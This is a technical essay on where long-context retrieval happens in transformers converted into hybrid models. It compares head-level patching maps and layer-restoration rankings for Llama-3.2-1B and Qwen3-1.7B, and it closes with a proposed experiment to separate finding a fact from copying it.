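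A layer with a few retrieval heads can also rank below a layer with none. Suppose one of a layer's 16 heads retrieves distant text, and restoring it lowers the loss by 0.10, while a substitute replaces the other 15 perfectly. That layer ranks below one whose 16 heads each lower the loss by 0.01, or 0.16 in total, by sharpening local predictions.

### The critical heads of Llama-3.2-1B

Bick and colleagues' method keeps individual heads instead of whole layers. They disabled each of the 512 heads of Llama-3.2-1B in turn by setting its output to zero, and measured accuracy on a synthetic task in which the model looks up a value by its key. They kept the heads whose removal lowered accuracy the most, replaced the others with state-space heads related to Mamba-2, and trained the resulting model by distillation on 12 billion tokens.

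Keeping ten attention heads, 2% of the total, recovered 95% of the teacher's average score on five tests that Bick and colleagues class as retrieval-heavy. Accuracy on the key lookup task rose from 13% with no attention heads to 99% with ten. The score on SWDE, the web-page extraction test, rose from 27.7 to 71.1, while the teacher scored 78.6. Keeping 20 heads raised scores only slightly further.

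The ranking is less certain below the first few heads. The model answers 6.1% of the lookups correctly without the most critical head, 15.3% without the twelfth, and 18.1% without the fortieth, so the twelfth and fortieth differ by less than three points. The intact model scores 99% on this kind of task, and removing any one of forty heads seems unlikely to lower accuracy that much. Bick and colleagues presumably ranked the heads on a much harder version.

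Their map can still be compared with a layer ranking, because Yang and colleagues published SMART scores for the same model. Of the map's 20 most critical heads, 15 are in layers 4 to 10, and none are in the last four of the 16 layers. SMART scores tend to be lowest in the middle layers, so the two profiles are nearly opposite, perhaps because KL divergence over all tokens gives late layers higher scores.

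### The critical heads of Qwen3-1.7B

Qwen3-1.7B allows a better comparison, because it has many published layer selections and a more careful map of heads. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, used activation patching on pairs of needle prompts about 4,000 tokens long. The two prompts in a pair were identical except for the answer, for example one number in place of another. They ran the model on the original prompt but gave one head the output it had produced on the altered prompt. If $m$ is the average lead, in logits, of the right answer over the wrong one, the head's importance is

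$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{patched}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{altered}}}.$$

For example, if the lead is 8 on the original prompt, −8 on the altered one and 7.2 after patching one head, that head's importance is 0.05. The researchers held the outputs of all later attention layers fixed so that later heads couldn't compensate. To find heads that contribute only through other heads, they then used path patching, which changes only what one head passes to another. After about two rounds of tracing back, they found no further contributors.

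Only 29 of the 448 heads reached an importance of 0.01, and 407 stayed below 0.005. As a check, Tan and colleagues swapped in the altered outputs of several heads at once. Needle accuracy collapsed when they swapped roughly the top 1% of heads, but changed little when they swapped the same number of random heads. Part of the collapse may come from the wrong number that the swapped heads supply, but a collapse would be unlikely if those heads weren't involved in carrying the answer.

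The critical heads that Tan and colleagues list are less scattered across the network than their description suggests. Ten layers contain both critical and replaceable heads, and the nine of these that they identify are layers 19 to 27, the last third of the model.

These are mostly not the layers that make good hybrids. The table shows how many of the seven full-attention layers lie in this range for each of four hybrids that Lan and colleagues built from the same model. All four use GDN as the substitute.

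| Full-attention layers | Number in layers 19–27 | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 6, 11, 13, 14, 16, 21 | 1 | 73.1 |
| 2, 3, 6, 11, 14, 21, 25 | 2 | 68.7 |
| 6, 11, 16, 17, 19, 20, 21 | 3 | 74.5 |
| 20, 21, 23, 24, 25, 26, 27 | 7 | 44.9 |

The hybrid that keeps seven of the nine layers with critical heads is by far the worst, while one that keeps only one of them, layer 21, comes close to the best. Restoration scores also differ from the map at the top of the network, where Tan and colleagues list layer 27 first but KL-guided selection with GDN ranks it 27th of 28.

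The map could still be right. The heads in layers 19 to 27 may well deliver the answer in the original model but fail in a hybrid whose first twenty layers are all linear, because those layers no longer produce the inputs the heads need. A hybrid that keeps layers 6, 11 and 21 can presumably learn to deliver the answer in another way during recovery training.

Tan and colleagues' method finds the heads that carry the answer but can miss heads that help to locate it, which may explain why layers 6 and 11 are absent from the map. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the answer. If the needle gives a number for Lisbon, a head that only records "this sentence is about Lisbon" has the same output in both prompts. Patching it changes nothing, so its importance is zero, even if the model could never find the number without it.

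### Retrieval in hybrids trained from scratch

Retraining can rebuild retrieval in a restored layer, so a high score may show only that the layer can support recall, not that the original model retrieved anything there. Hybrids trained from scratch are a good test of how much retrieval depends on the architecture, because they don't start from a model that already retrieves in particular layers.

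Qiao and colleagues tracked where the needle arrives in such hybrids, which alternate full-attention and efficient layers. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier to identify the needle from the vector of the prompt's last token after that layer. In every hybrid, accuracy rose almost only at full-attention layers in the middle of the network. In a comparable model with full attention everywhere, it rose gradually over all the middle layers. The information therefore arrives at layers where the designers chose to place full attention, and they could have chosen other layers.

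The efficient layers still influence how quickly retrieval heads form. Qiao and colleagues found that the heads form later when the neighbouring sliding-window layers have larger windows. A window of 2,048 tokens covers most of what the next prediction needs, so training does little to make the full-attention layers look further back.

However, retrieval doesn't always develop in the full-attention layers. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*, trained hybrids with 3.6 million parameters to copy five digits after a gap of 64 or 8,192 blank spaces. Each model had two full-attention layers and two layers of Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a linear attention similar to GDN. To measure a layer's contribution, they replaced its output at the last position with its output from a prompt containing a different digit, and recorded how much the model's preference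 for the correct digit fell.

Without intervention, the KDA layers took over retrieval, even across the gap of 8,192 spaces. When Shen and colleagues froze the weights of those layers partway through training, the contribution of the full-attention layers immediately rose sharply. If the freeze began before about step 125, full attention kept its lead and even extended it after the KDA layers were unfrozen. After later freezes, the KDA layers took over retrieval again. Shen and colleagues conclude that the layers compete, because whichever learns to retrieve first removes the errors that the others would have learned from.

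The task probably explains the apparent conflict with Qiao and colleagues' results. Five digits followed by blank spaces fit easily into KDA's fixed-size matrix, and nothing in the gap interferes with them. Ordinary long documents contain far more than the matrix can hold. Shen and colleagues also found that full attention became more important as they raised the share of long gaps in the training data.

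If layers compete in the same way during conversion, restoration scores are biased towards hosting, because the restored layer starts retraining with the kind of early advantage that decided the outcome in Shen and colleagues' models. Nobody has tested this in a converted network.

### Whether a good hybrid proves the location

Good recall in a hybrid does not by itself show that it kept the layers that did the retrieval. Bick and colleagues' results allow a partial check, because they also built hybrids of Llama-3.2-1B that keep whole layers at regular intervals. The table lists each hybrid's SWDE score and how many of the ten most critical heads are in the layers it kept.

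| Full-attention layers (of 16) | Heads kept | Critical heads among them | SWDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 10, 14 | 128 | 2 | 75.6 |
| 0, 5, 10, 15 | 128 | 4 | 75.2 |
| 0, 4, 8, 12 | 128 | 5 | 73.0 |
| 3, 7, 11, 15 | 128 | 1 | 69.0 |
| 1, 5, 9, 13 | 128 | 2 | 61.1 |
| 4, 9, 14 | 96 | 2 | 70.7 |
| 3, 8, 13 | 96 | 3 | 68.1 |
| 2, 7, 12 | 96 | 1 | 62.2 |
| 1, 6, 11 | 96 | 0 | 50.9 |
| the ten critical heads only | 10 | 10 | 71.1 |

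Layouts with more critical heads tend to score higher on SWDE. Across the nine regular layouts, the correlation is 0.70, and the layout without any critical heads scores lowest. A hybrid with only the ten critical heads also beats several layouts with ten times as many heads. Bick and colleagues don't report the natural control, a hybrid with ten random heads, but the comparison with whole layers makes it unlikely that just any ten heads would work as well.

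But the relation is too loose to infer a location from a score. The best layout contains only two critical heads, and the layout 1, 5, 9, 13 scores 14 points lower even though it also contains two, including the most critical one. Part of this gap comes from differences in training. The same layout scored 68.0 on SWDE instead of 61.1 when Bick and colleagues converted the other layers in stages instead of all at once.

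Tan and colleagues ran the control with random heads, in hybrids of Qwen3-1.7B that keep a quarter of all heads and use GDN for the rest. The scores are accuracies on simple needle tests, averaged separately over contexts of 16K and 32K tokens and contexts of 64K to 256K tokens.

| How they chose the full-attention heads | 16K–32K | 64K–256K |
|---|---|---|
| Most important heads in the whole network | 98.7 | 81.7 |
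| Most important heads within each layer | 91.1 | 65.2 |
| Random heads within each layer | 87.1 | 65.3 |
| The same positions in every layer | 85.6 | 62.6 |
| Random heads in the whole network | 59.4 | 33.0 |

The second and third rows keep the same number of heads in each layer and differ only in which heads they keep. Choosing the right heads instead of random ones adds four points at the shorter lengths and nothing at the longer ones. On harder tests with several needles, it adds 7.4 points at the shorter lengths and loses 1.4 at the longer ones. Random heads can therefore take on most of the retrieval after distillation, as the hosting reading predicts.

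Most of the top row's advantage comes from how it distributes heads across layers. This somewhat weakens Tan and colleagues' argument that hybrids should be planned by head because layers are too coarse a unit. The distribution matters at smaller budgets too. When one head in eight was kept, choosing heads strictly by importance gave 58.1% at the longer lengths. Reserving at least one head for every layer raised this to 81.0%, even though it replaced some important heads with unimportant ones. A hybrid apparently needs a little full attention even at depths where the original model has no critical heads.

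Tan and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their results. They class only 6.5% of heads as critical, yet hybrids that keep 10% of heads perform noticeably worse than those that keep 25%. They suggest that the importance scores may be incomplete, partly because backup heads can hide a head's role, or that the training can't yet preserve the model's abilities with so few full-attention heads.

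There is also direct evidence that conversion changes which parts of the model do which work. Bick and colleagues took a finished Llama hybrid with 20 attention heads and 492 state-space heads and disabled the heads one at a time. They called a head crucial if accuracy on the key lookup task fell below 70% without it. Eleven attention heads were crucial, but only 5 state-space heads were. They conclude that retrieval stayed in the attention heads they had kept.

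On average, the importance of heads carried over to the hybrid, but it changed a great deal for individual heads. In the original model, the second most critical of all 512 heads was in layer 4. In the hybrid, disabling either of the two attention heads in layer 4 still leaves accuracy at about 80%, so that head now ranks 14th at best among the 20 attention heads. Disabling a single state-space head in layer 9 lowers accuracy to 1.6%, making it the fourth most damaging head to disable in the hybrid. When Bick and colleagues shrank the memory of the state-space heads by reducing the state size from 64 to 8, accuracy on key lookup fell from 99.3% to 90.0%, perhaps because some of these heads do the gathering.

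Researchers who edit facts in language models have faced the same problem. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find the layers in which a model appears to store a fact, and then changed the fact by editing the weights of one layer. The tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit. An edit can succeed by overriding a fact at a layer that doesn't store it. Similarly, recovery training can create a new route for retrieval through a layer that did little retrieval before.

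### Restoring query and key weights after fine-tuning

If a few layers do the retrieval in an ordinary transformer, repairing only those layers should restore damaged recall. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is mostly about hybrids, but it includes one of the few tests of this idea.

They found that training hybrids on worked solutions to mathematics problems damages long-range recall. In a 9-billion-parameter hybrid, accuracy on one needle test with 256K tokens fell from 52.0% to 22.8%. They then put back the earlier query and key weights, which determine the tokens a layer attends to, and left the other weights alone. Accuracy recovered to 42.6%, and the model kept most of its gains in mathematics. In a smaller hybrid, putting back the value weights instead of the query and key weights lowered accuracy on three of four needle tests.

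This shows that the hybrids' recall depends heavily on the query and key weights of their full-attention layers. Zhou and colleagues restored all the full-attention layers in each hybrid, so the experiment doesn't test a ranking of layers.

Zhou and colleagues used a ranking only for ordinary transformers. For each layer, they set the query and key weights to zero and measured the drop in average accuracy on SQuAD, FDA and SWDE. In Mistral 7B, this makes the layer attend equally to every earlier token, so it can no longer pick out a particular one. This is milder than bypassing the layer, because the layer still adds an average of the values to the residual stream. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics and restored the query and key weights in the top quarter of layers.

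| Model and prompt length | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Top quarter of layers restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 32K tokens | 99.8 | 65.8 | 70.0 |
| Mistral 7B, 64K tokens | 81.0 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 64K tokens | 99.6 | 90.8 | 93.4 |

The repair recovers 12% of the loss in Mistral at 32K tokens and less than 1% at 64K. In Qwen it recovers 30%, but Qwen had lost little. These results give little support to the idea that most of the retrieval happens in the top-ranked layers.

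The experiment can't distinguish between several explanations of this result. The ranking may have picked the wrong layers, the damage may be spread over many layers, or the damage may lie outside the query and key weights. Restoring these weights in every layer would have shown how much a perfect choice of layers could recover, but Zhou and colleagues don't report this test for ordinary transformers. They also don't report restoring random or low-ranked layers, so even the gain in Qwen is weak evidence for the ranking, because any nine layers might have worked as well. Nor do they list the nine layers, so the selection can't be compared with Li and colleagues' restoration ranking of the same model.

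### A test on the original model

An experiment could settle much of this without training any large model. Qwen3-1.7B would be a good subject because researchers have already ranked its layers with three substitutes and mapped its heads.

1. **Write prompts that separate finding from copying.** Each prompt of about 24,000 tokens contains several facts such as "The code for Lisbon is 4172" and asks for one of them at the end. One altered copy changes the number. Another exchanges the names of two cities, so that the numbers stay where they are but the question now leads to a different one. Patching with the second copy should reveal the heads that locate the fact, which Tan and colleagues' prompts can miss. Every prompt also needs a far and a near version, as in the control described earlier.

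2. **Map the heads of the intact model.** The researchers patch each of the 448 heads with its output from each altered copy, in both directions, and use path patching to find out which heads pass information to which others. They should finish this map before they look at any layer scores, and check it on prompts that they held back.

3. **Score the layers without retraining.** They put a window of 2,048 tokens on every layer, for both the prompt and the answer, and lift it in one layer at a time. They repeat the scoring with GDN and with Lightning Attention, training only the substitutes, each to imitate its own layer. All the original weights stay frozen. A layer's score is its gain on the far prompts minus its gain on the near ones.

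4. **Restore pairs of layers.** The model has 378 pairs. With 64 prompts and windows as the substitute, this would take about ten GPU hours at the speed that Tang and colleagues reported for a larger model, and twice that for both the far and the near versions. If the map shows that a head in layer 11 feeds one in layer 20, restoring both layers should gain more than the sum of their separate scores.

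5. **Restore parts of a layer.** In each high-ranked layer, the researchers lift the window only for the heads on the map, and then only for the same number of random heads in that layer.

6. **Retrain last.** They then retrain some of the restored networks as Li and colleagues do, including several in which the restored layer has no heads on the map.

The simplest analysis would compare each layer's score with the summed importance of its heads. With 28 layers, a rank correlation below about 0.37 could easily arise by chance. Even a higher correlation could arise because both quantities peak at similar depths, so head importance should predict the layer scores better than depth alone does.

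The fifth step tests this most directly. A layer's score comes from heads that retrieve in the original model if two mapped heads out of 16 recover most of it and two random heads recover almost none, but not if the random heads recover just as much. The last step measures hosting, because a layer without any mapped heads can reach a high score only if retraining gives it a function it didn't have before.

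Layers 6 and 11 would be the most interesting cases, because every selection method keeps them but Tan and colleagues do not report critical heads in either. If exchanging the names reveals important heads there, these layers probably help the original model find the right fact. If it doesn't, hybrids need them for some other reason.
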